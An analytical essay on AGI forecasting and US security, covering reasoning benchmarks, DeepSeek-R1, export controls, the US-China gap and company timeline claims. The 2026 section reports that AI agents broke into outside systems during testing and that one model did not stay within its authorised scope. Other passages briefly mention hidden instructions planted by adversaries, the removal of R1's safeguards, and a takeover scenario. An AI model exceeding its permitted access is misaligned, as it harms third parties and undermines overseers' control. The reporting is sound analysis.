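In June 2025 Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which The Washington Times said had "turned heads from Silicon Valley to Washington". The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty could be raised in small steps. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A puzzle with n discs needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The models solved the easier versions, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, even though they had room for longer ones.

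The best-known reply, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributed much of the collapse to the design of the test. Some of the puzzles required more text than a model could produce in one answer, and some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. Models did much better on the Tower of Hanoi when asked for a short program that would generate the moves, which suggests they could produce the method but not carry it out step by step over hundreds of moves. For an analyst worried about AI that writes software, the ability to write the program matters most, but the collapse is still a warning for one who wants a system to follow a long procedure without error.

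Apple researchers had also found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on school mathematics questions when the researchers added irrelevant details, such as a remark that five of the kiwis in a count were smaller than average. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes this finding in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

The 2026 results make it much harder to argue that language models cannot reason. Near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems are hard to explain as repeating familiar patterns, and SimpleBench was designed to catch the kind of common-sense failure Kannegieter had in mind. Kirgis warns, however, that developers can optimise models for such tests in ways that do not generalise. FrontierMath answers are also easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on problems with that property. Mitchell (2026), in *Jagged Intelligence*,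 still describes AI as excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

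### What scores cannot show about military and economic effects

Most tests use narrow tasks with clear instructions. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that jobs are messier and more open-ended, and that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. A model can score well on each part of a job and still have a low chance of completing all of it. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the job without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), assuming errors are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99% per step, the figure is 82%. Both are far below the "five nines" (99.999%) that the Pentagon's AI chief wanted in 2023.

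Tests also leave out much of what people know about their workplace. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, Toner described a colleague who manages CSET's finances. The job involves using awkward university software, following guidance that may be out of date and knowing whom to ask for an exception. The work is not intellectually extraordinary, but the knowledge it requires is hard to put into a prompt. A military headquarters probably relies on at least as much knowledge of this kind, so a model's economic and military value will depend partly on how far organisations change their procedures to suit it.

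In military use, an opposing force has every reason to feed a model false information or hidden instructions, whereas a scientist's data is not designed to mislead it. Toner, who works on military uses of AI, sees this as one reason capabilities may remain uneven across fields. Tests that do not include an opponent cannot measure how a system would perform against one.

Scores can also understate the threat a model poses. Toner stressed that uneven AI could still be very disruptive. An attacker can choose the tasks at which a model is strongest, and when breaking into a computer network, can often tell at once whether an attempt has worked. If failed attempts take little effort and go unnoticed, a model that succeeds 5% of the time may be good enough for the attacker, even though a defender who relied on it would be wrong 95% of the time.

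## DeepSeek-R1 and the estimate of the American lead

On 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's second inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model about as capable as OpenAI's o1. Within a week, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. Investors feared that if a little-known company could match the American leaders cheaply, the world might need far fewer chips.

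DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's parameters, which OpenAI had not done with o1. R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek released smaller models too. It made these by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. In Defense One's *How DeepSeek changed the future of AI*, Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at Berkeley, explained that DeepSeek had started from the open models Llama and Qwen and that the smaller models could run on a laptop or phone. Using the largest version online cost about one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1, according to Lawfare.

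### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the shock came from a single number, $5.576 million. This was the reported cost of training V3, the ordinary language model that DeepSeek later turned into R1, and not the cost of R1 itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) based the figure on 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

According to the V3 report, this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes the extra training that produced R1. DeepSeek disclosed the cost of that training only later, in the version of its paper that *Nature* published. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it cost $294,000, which brings the total for both models to about $5.9 million.

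Neither figure includes salaries or the cost of buying chips. SemiAnalysis, a consulting firm that cited anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had spent $1.63 billion on servers. This is nearly 300 times the famous number because it covers all the computing equipment the two companies were thought to own, rather than the rent on 2,048 chips for about two months. The famous number is a rough guide to what it would cost to repeat DeepSeek's final training run, while the SemiAnalysis estimate is a rough guide to what it takes to build a laboratory that can design one.

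Lennart Heim, who studied computing power at RAND, said on a Just Security podcast that DeepSeek's number attracted so much attention partly because American companies do not publish comparable figures. He added that many people had misread the number.

DeepSeek's low training cost was also closer to the existing trend than it seemed. CSIS cites an estimate by Epoch AI that better algorithms make AI about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $50 million to train would cost about $5.6 million two years later. DeepSeek still deserved credit for real inventions. American researchers soon reproduced some of its results, which disproved an early rumour that they were all Chinese propaganda.

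### Why Washington was surprised

DeepSeek surprised the American government, according to Katrina Mulligan, who manages OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials. Before the release of o1, her team told senior officials that OpenAI believed it was four to six months ahead of its competition. DeepSeek caught up five months later. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mulligan called this a "jarring moment" for her company, its competitors and the government, because they had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese.

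If Mulligan's account is right, OpenAI estimated its lead accurately but wrongly assumed that its nearest rival was American. She gave that account in June 2025, though, and her company had an interest in how officials saw both its foresight and the Chinese threat.

Several warnings preceded R1's release. In February 2024, AI specialists working with the Pentagon told a government symposium that China had caught up and was ahead in some areas, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* notes that Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek and its pursuit of AGI as early as 2023. DeepSeek had also published results from a preview of R1 in November 2024. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations nevertheless said they were surprised.

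Specialists in computing were much calmer about R1. Andrew Reddie of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab told Defense One that its performance was "entirely unsurprising" to people who had followed the falling cost of AI. Heim said he was surprised by how surprised everyone else was. CSIS considered the technical gains predictable, but not their Chinese origin. R1 seems to have changed the views of officials and investors more than those of the analysts who knew the field best.

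### The size of the lead

*Is China or the United States Winning the Race in AI Innovation?* (Chilukuri, Beecher and colleagues, 2025) contains four experts' reactions, written for the national-security site War on the Rocks. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS wrote that R1 had "humbled" those who thought China was years behind. He did not conclude that the American lead was gone, because R1 was still behind o3, OpenAI's next model, and he expected China to struggle if the United States enforced its export controls properly.

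*DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025) collected the views of fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, of which Froman is president. Michael Horowitz wrote that American companies were still ahead, but that being first might bring only a limited advantage in this generation of AI, since DeepSeek had built on other companies' models. Given his 2010 book, Horowitz seems to have applied an old view to new facts rather than changed his mind. Chip Usher of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology competition, told The Cipher Brief that R1 showed how quickly China could close the gap "if a gap exists".

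Estimates of the American lead depended heavily on which American model an analyst compared with R1. Chilukuri chose o1, which OpenAI had first released four months earlier. Two weeks later, CNAS's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) described R1 as comparable to GPT-4, which was 22 months old. The two CNAS articles therefore implied very different gaps. The comparison with o1 is better because R1 and o1 are both reasoning models and GPT-4 is not.

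### The spread of powerful models

Analysts agreed more about how fast capabilities would spread. Usher called the open release a "real boon" to hostile cyber and disinformation groups, and said that China, Iran and North Korea could now adapt a very capable model at little cost. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director, worried that users could easily remove R1's safeguards and ask it for help with ransomware or explosives, though she had not yet seen a detailed analysis of the model's weaknesses.

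Heim and Huang argued that greater efficiency would inevitably spread AI capabilities, whatever the United States did about chips. Governments would therefore need to make society more resilient as well as try to slow their rivals down. Greater efficiency also helps the leading companies, since a company with more chips can use a more efficient method to train a better model. R1 could therefore make existing capabilities available to everyone without enabling DeepSeek to develop more advanced ones.

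Others worried more about commercial spread. Keegan McBride, an Oxford lecturer affiliated with CNAS, asked on the Just Security podcast whether it was scarier that China could make such a model or that universities and many countries had "dropped everything" to use it. He feared that much of the world would come to run on Chinese AI even if the United States had the best models. Heim thought models were easy to replace and worried more about data centres and telephone networks, which are harder to replace. Lauren Wagner, a researcher and investor, said on the same podcast that the benefits of open models still outweighed the risks because more people could examine them and build protections.

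Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, agreed that smaller organisations could now use such models. But she told Defense One that the models were too prone to error for combat, as the skeptics had argued in 2023. Lower cost does not make a model more reliable, so R1 gave her little reason to change her mind.

Some of the alarm had nothing to do with R1's capabilities. The U.S. Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek at all, and Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, warned that the Chinese government could see whatever people typed into the app. The same concern would apply to a popular Chinese shopping app, so it is weak evidence of how analysts viewed AI progress.

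### AGI timing

R1 seems to have changed estimates of the American lead, and of how fast capabilities spread, far more than estimates of when AGI would arrive. In these early reactions, only Ewbank raised the timing of AGI directly. If new models could be built quickly and cheaply, she asked, "does that mean that the timeline collapses a little bit?" She did not answer, but said a shorter timeline would make safety and governance more urgent.

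Sebastian Mallaby of CFR reported that machine-learning scientists were excited because R1 had trained on problems that a model had generated, which might remove the shortage of good training data. Heim expected quick improvements in 2025, as more researchers worked on a method that was still new and needed relatively little computing power. Both gave reasons to expect faster progress, but neither put a date on AGI. Kat Duffy, also of CFR, mentioned AGI only to say that America's focus on it did not match the needs of most countries, which wanted useful AI as soon as possible.

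This uneven effect makes sense because R1 matched a capability that o1 already had. An analyst who knew about o1 learned that others could reproduce that capability cheaply, but not much about what the next model would be able to do. An analyst who had missed o1 might have learned at the same time that the capability existed and that others could reproduce it cheaply.

The evidence is still thin. Editors had asked these experts about China, so their silence on AGI may reflect the question rather than their beliefs. None of them gave estimates from both before and after R1. Some people in Washington were also already worried about AGI before R1. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation.

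### Had export controls failed, or not yet begun to work?

R1 also started an argument about export controls, in which both sides used the same facts. One side held that the controls had failed and perhaps even helped China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation," because Chinese engineers who could not buy more computing power learned to use what they had more efficiently. It argued that China would still have these better methods once it could make its own advanced chips. The commentary added that smuggling was common and that Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad.

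Defenders of the controls replied that they had barely started. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed within the rules. But as CSIS explains, Nvidia builds its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts by blowing tiny fuses. It used the same technique to slow the A100's data exchange without reducing its processing power, and legally sold the modified chip to China. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a similar adaptation of a newer chip.

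Former officials told CSIS that the government knew about the loophole by December 2022, but the Biden administration did not close it until October 2023. Heim and Huang therefore treated that date as the start of the real restrictions, which they said "haven't yet had time to bite". DeepSeek's parent company had also bought 10,000 A100 chips before any controls existed. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) suggests that early access to so much computing power may have helped DeepSeek find its more efficient methods.

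The claim that the controls helped China is also weak because AI companies everywhere already had strong financial reasons to become more efficient. DeepSeek's results should be compared with what it would have achieved with unlimited chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. CSIS adds that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so those it did not sell to China went to customers elsewhere, mostly in the United States.

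The claim that export controls have not yet taken effect can become impossible to disprove. Heim made it somewhat easier to test by arguing that the controls would not stop a Chinese company from training one good model, but would make it hard to train ten or to serve billions of users. He took DeepSeek's restrictions on new sign-ups after R1's release as an early sign of a chip shortage, although the company blamed cyberattacks. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* made a more specific prediction, that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power.

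### What later evidence shows about the controls

By 2026, evidence supported both sides. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee in April that the controls had slowed China in the near term by making large-scale computing harder to obtain. Chan (2026) also said they had pushed China to build its own chip industry. Chinese chips made up 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90% before 2023.

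That market share does not necessarily reflect better chips, because Chinese chipmakers would gain share even without improving if the law kept their main competitor out. Chan expected individual Chinese chips to remain well behind Nvidia's. China's main bottleneck was its limited capacity to manufacture advanced chips, which he attributed to separate restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

The simplest form of Heim's prediction about users has proved less accurate. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, had passed 100 million daily users. The chip shortage evidently did not prevent a mass-market Chinese service, though it may still limit how much computing each user gets. Such a limit would matter more for agents, which can work for hours, than for a chatbot that answers a quick question.

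Open weights also weaken the controls in a way the early debate mostly overlooked, because a foreign company that downloads a Chinese model runs it on its own chips. China's chip shortage then limits how much Chinese companies can run their models for customers, but not how widely others use those models. Chan told the committee that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb's customer-service agent relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

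Distillation is another way around the controls, since it lets a company benefit from a rival's spending on chips. In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. CSIS considered the evidence quite strong, partly because early DeepSeek models often answered "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. By 2026, Anthropic had accused several Chinese laboratories of large distillation campaigns. Chan thought companies should prevent such campaigns, but that distillation did not fully explain China's progress because it can improve a model only so far.

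### The lag in 2026

Since R1, estimates of the gap have mostly stayed within a few months of one another, though they do not all measure the same thing. *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) compare the two countries' models. Bengio and colleagues compare open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country of origin.

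| Date | Estimated gap | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, before o1 | 4–6 months | OpenAI and its competition | Mulligan's account |
| May 2025 | 3–6 months | American and Chinese models | Recorded Future |
| 2026 | 3–12 months, depending on the capability | Closed and open-weight models | Bengio and colleagues |
| April 2026 | "Several months or more" | American and Chinese models | Chan |
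| 2026 | 2–3 months | American and Chinese models | The Cipher Brief |
| July 2026 | "Just a few months" | American and Chinese models | DW |

The sources disagree more about how large the gap used to be. According to DW's report, China was up to five years behind before it caught up, while the Cipher Brief article starts from an assumed American lead of more than a year. In 2024, OpenAI put its own lead at only four to six months. If that was right, the lead has barely changed since, and the apparent narrowing came from correcting an earlier overestimate.

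Estimates of the American lead also change with each release. AEI quotes Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI as concluding in 2026 that China appeared to have "nearly erased" the lead. A Washington Post story carried by The Nightly instead reported that American companies had seemed comfortably ahead for months, until a wave of new Chinese models put the size of their lead in doubt again. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, unsettled financial markets in July 2026 much as R1 had. A Wall Street Journal reporter told PBS that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba approached the best American systems at a much lower price.

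The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. Suppose that the longest task a leading model can handle doubles every four months, and that its rival is always four months behind. When the leader can handle an eight-hour task, the rival can handle a four-hour one. A year later the leader can handle a 64-hour task and the rival a 32-hour one, so the difference has grown from 4 hours to 32.

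For an official worried about misuse, the lag is roughly the time available to prepare. If open-weight models acquire a dangerous skill six months after a closed model does, defenders have six months to fix the weaknesses that the skill exploits. After that, nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The range of 3 to 12 months therefore matters a lot. An average across all capabilities could mislead a government that cares mainly about cyberattacks, because open models might be closer to the leaders or further behind in that area.

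### Is China trying to build AGI?

R1 made many Americans think of China as a competitor in a race to AGI. Chan told the House committee that this view was mostly wrong. He said that Chinese policymakers wanted AI as a general-purpose technology for manufacturing, healthcare, government and other sectors, and that AGI was not their goal. He pointed to national plans from 2017 onwards and to Beijing's interest in robots. McBride had similarly argued in early 2025 that China would bet on spreading AI widely while the United States built the most advanced systems.

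Spending plans are consistent with Chan's view but do not prove it. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China might be spending less because it has other priorities or because it cannot get the chips and capital for a larger effort, and Chan gave both explanations.

Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China commission that had recommended the AGI programme, saw China differently, telling The Washington Times in May 2025 that export controls would lead Chinese engineers to look for "alternative pathways". The newspaper presented this as a reason for China's different approaches to AGI. The Washington Times (2025) also reported him saying that month that the Chinese were "doing better than we think they are" and that he assumed their best work was still hidden. If their best work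 is hidden, published plans are a poor guide to what China is doing, but his assumption is hard to test.

Kuiken and Chan could both be right, because Kuiken was talking about engineers and laboratories, while Chan, who testified nearly a year later, was talking about policymakers. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and a DeepSeek job advertisement called AGI "the violent beauty of model x data x computing power". CNAS reports that DeepSeek's official status as a "national high-tech enterprise" brings it tax advantages, subsidies and research grants. Beijing could therefore help to pay for AGI research without having made AGI a national goal, and could adopt the goal later if a Chinese company came close to achieving it.

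## What the AI companies said about timelines, and how far analysts believed them

Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, became Washington's best-known argument for AGI by 2027. OpenAI had dismissed him from its safety staff two months earlier. He extrapolated from growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with gains in how efficiently developers use it. Both had been growing about threefold a year, so effective compute had been growing about tenfold. By his account, four years of such growth had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a clever high-school student (GPT-4). He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, to models that could do the work of an AI researcher.

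Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on both measured growth rates and a comparison of AI models to students at different school levels, which is only an analogy. He also had a financial interest in the subject, since he later ran an investment fund that bet on rapid AI progress.

His military claims were just as bold. A Perry World House essay quotes him as expecting AGI to provide "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and to be able to overthrow the American government. The essay ridicules such visions but concedes that similar fears are widespread among defence intellectuals.

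In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In its annual report, the commission proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so much of the money would have gone to the companies that were telling Washington AGI was close. It also asked the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The commission, whose job is to warn Congress about China, evidently thought AGI worth a national programme, but its recommendation contains no date for AGI and so is not evidence that the commissioners accepted Aschenbrenner's.

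Those companies soon became more explicit. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In March, Anthropic told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later compared the submission with an earlier essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and concluded that "powerful AI" meant roughly "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It could not tell whether the prediction referred to the lower end or the middle of some range of capability, which makes the forecast hard to mark as wrong when its date arrives.

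### How much an interested party's word should count

Company leaders know things that outsiders do not, such as how well their unreleased models perform. They would also have reasons to call AGI close if it were not, because the claim attracts investors and engineers and makes governments more willing to help. Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh these two facts. In its odds form, it is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

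The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing a claim if it is true, divided by the chance of hearing it if it is false. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of AGI by a certain date at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. A chief executive then announces that AGI will arrive by that date. The analyst thinks the executive would be 99% likely to say this if it were true and 90% likely if it were false, so the ratio is 1.1. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 1.1 to 9, or about 11%.

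Someone with little to gain might be 90% likely to make the same statement if it were true and 30% likely if it were false. The ratio is then 3, the new odds are 3 to 9, and the analyst's estimate rises to 25%.

Repeated statements should raise an analyst's estimate only modestly. Five independent statements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, have a combined ratio of about 1.6, which raises the analyst's estimate from 10% to about 15%. If the five speakers are repeating one another, the estimate should rise only to about 11%.

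People with a stake in AI can still be right about timelines, and readers can disagree about how much to trust them. *Broken Kill Chain*, an article on the military-affairs site SOFREP, treats Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as credible because he is "not some basement-dwelling doomer" but someone who builds the technology. A more suspicious reader would trust him less because he builds it.

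The best argument for trusting the companies more is their forecasting record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

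Todd had argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge, although he judged his own forecasts too slow. Unexpectedly fast progress also makes the people with the boldest predictions look good. His results are a good reason to take company forecasts about the next year or so seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about AGI forecasts, because nobody can score those yet.

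### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI agents take over programming and then AI research, with each generation building a cleverer one. China steals an American model, and in one of the two endings the AIs kill everyone. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of the debate, notes that Vice President JD Vance seemed to refer to the scenario in an interview that May. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, called the scenario a work of fiction.

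The story suited a security audience unusually well because it presented AGI as a crisis with rival states, spies and a president who must decide. This made it useful for planning but also easy to believe too much, since each detail that makes a story more vivid also makes it less likely to come true exactly as written. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has an 11% chance of happening (0.8¹⁰).

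The title also suggested more confidence than the group had. Kokotajlo later said the group's timelines already extended past 2027 when it published. 2027 was the group's most likely date for fully autonomous coding, and some members expected it later. An analyst who heard only the title could easily have taken it for a firm prediction.

### GPT-5

In *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian edition of an article for MIT Technology Review, Lovely calls OpenAI's August 2025 release of GPT-5 the most hyped AI launch ever. Altman had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject and told a podcaster that it made him feel useless. Many people expected a large step towards AGI, but the launch had a run of technical faults, and OpenAI suddenly removed its older models before quickly restoring them. GPT-5 got the best scores on several tests, but many users thought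 it was worse than its predecessors in everyday use.

Skeptics, including some in the White House, now had a test case. Lovely reports that David Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser, said the predictions of doom were wrong. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had in effect disproved it. Both men had been technology investors and wanted light regulation, so their statements deserve the same caution as Altman's.

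They also read too much into one product, GPT-5. If an analyst thought such a disappointment was 60% likely if AGI was far away and 40% likely if it was near, it would lower a 10% estimate that AGI was near to about 7%. GPT-5 fell well short of Altman's description but kept up with the existing trend. METR estimated its time horizon at about two and a quarter hours, against an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an opinion article in the New York Times that autumn, similarly rejected the idea that AI had reached a plateau.

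Less than two weeks after the launch, Eric Schmidt and Selina Xu published an op-ed in the same newspaper. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a congressional commission on AI and national security, and Xu worked on China and technology in his office. They wrote that nobody could be sure how soon AGI would arrive. They feared that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public and distracting the United States from using the AI it already had, while China concentrated on using existing AI. Horowitz and Kahn made a similar case in Foreign Affairs the following month.

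Schmidt's views appear to have shifted, most clearly on what the government and the industry should pay attention to. In March 2025 he had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treated superintelligence as a matter of deterrence between great powers. But that paper had also opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI, and the op-ed did not call AGI impossible or even distant. The two pieces also had different co-authors and readers. The op-ed appeared so soon after GPT-5 that it is unclear whether the model's release influenced it.

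Some forecasters pushed their dates back. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, as saying that many people had done so over the past year "as they realise how jagged AI performance is". By January 2026 Kokotajlo's group expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

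### The restraint of 2026

By September 2026 the companies sounded more alarmed than confident. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to the first of these whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that the industry did not need to slow down.

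The companies had also begun to hold back their own work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during testing. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped most work in which its most capable models used tools. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

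Actions like these can be better evidence than words, because a company that does not believe its own warnings has less reason to act on them at its own expense. OpenAI gave up sales of a nearly finished product in the same week that Google announced a new flagship model, which is hard to dismiss as publicity.

But the companies had other reasons to stop. After a break-in, a pause limits legal liability and may head off harsher regulation, whether AGI is two years away or 20. Two of Amodei's three steps would also restrain his competitors. The pause didn't seem to frighten investors, either. Within days of it in September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A company that warns its product may be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. By late November, as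 Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and its sister model Sol.

The pauses also suggest that OpenAI could not fully control its models, which could be true of models well short of AGI. An analyst who put the chance that AGI was near at 10%, and thought the pauses were 1.5 times as likely if it was near as if it was not, should raise that estimate to about 14%. The pauses deserve more weight than a blog post by Altman, but they are not enough on their own to make a doubter expect AGI soon.

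Individuals were sometimes willing to give up more money than their companies were. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to lose him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep his shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* (2026) still treated Coxon with suspicion, who had appeared on almost every television channel in one night to ask for regulation.

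Sacrifices of this kind are good evidence that someone is sincere, but weaker evidence that they are right, because sincere people with the same employer, colleagues and data can share a mistake. Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to create superintelligent AI, in which case it does not matter how sincerely their employees fear it.

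### How the Trump administration answered

President Trump rejected the request to slow down. Within days of Amodei's essay, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Axios reported. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

He was more receptive to measures that did not affect the pace of development. On 25 September, his administration announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. He then put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

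The White House had probably not come to accept what Krishnan called disproved a year earlier, although its vocabulary suggests otherwise. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* points out that Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general. The accord and the China channel are better evidence of a change, but they suggest only that the administration had begun to treat AI incidents as a security problem.

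### November 2026: an outside check

A few weeks later, on 5 November, METR published a more independent estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that progress, measured on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI.

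Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, set out what this implied for the *AI 2027* group's forecasts. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times what it was. That figure put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down. They counted this as achieved once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI.

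This was the latest of several revisions. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had said their dates were only slightly shorter than before (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

| When they forecast | Milestone | Expected date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous coding | 2027 (most likely year) | Irish Examiner |
| January 2026 | Fully autonomous coding | Early 2030s | Antena 3 |
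| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 (previously late 2029) | Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's view | 50% chance before 2029 | Lifland and colleagues |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, whole group | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the milestones differ, but the direction of the changes is clear enough. The group moved its dates later after a year of uneven performance, then earlier again when progress sped up. These revisions make its members more credible than people whose dates never move, but they also show that no single date deserves much confidence.

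METR had less to gain from its finding than Anthropic did, so by the reasoning above, its finding should carry more weight. Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and a finding that surprises the people who report it is less likely to be wishful thinking. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it said could have helped its competitors. Mother Jones also reports doubts about METR's independence, because METR needs Anthropic's permission for access.

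That month, Anthropic made a more formal statement in a filing ahead of its planned sale of shares. It disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, as Dean Ball recounts in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026). Claims in such a filing are more credible than claims in an interview because false ones can lead to lawsuits. But companies also have good legal reasons to list every risk they can think of, and "may" commits Anthropic to very little. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, reports that some skeptics attributed Anthropic's gains to its spending on computing power, which was growing even faster.

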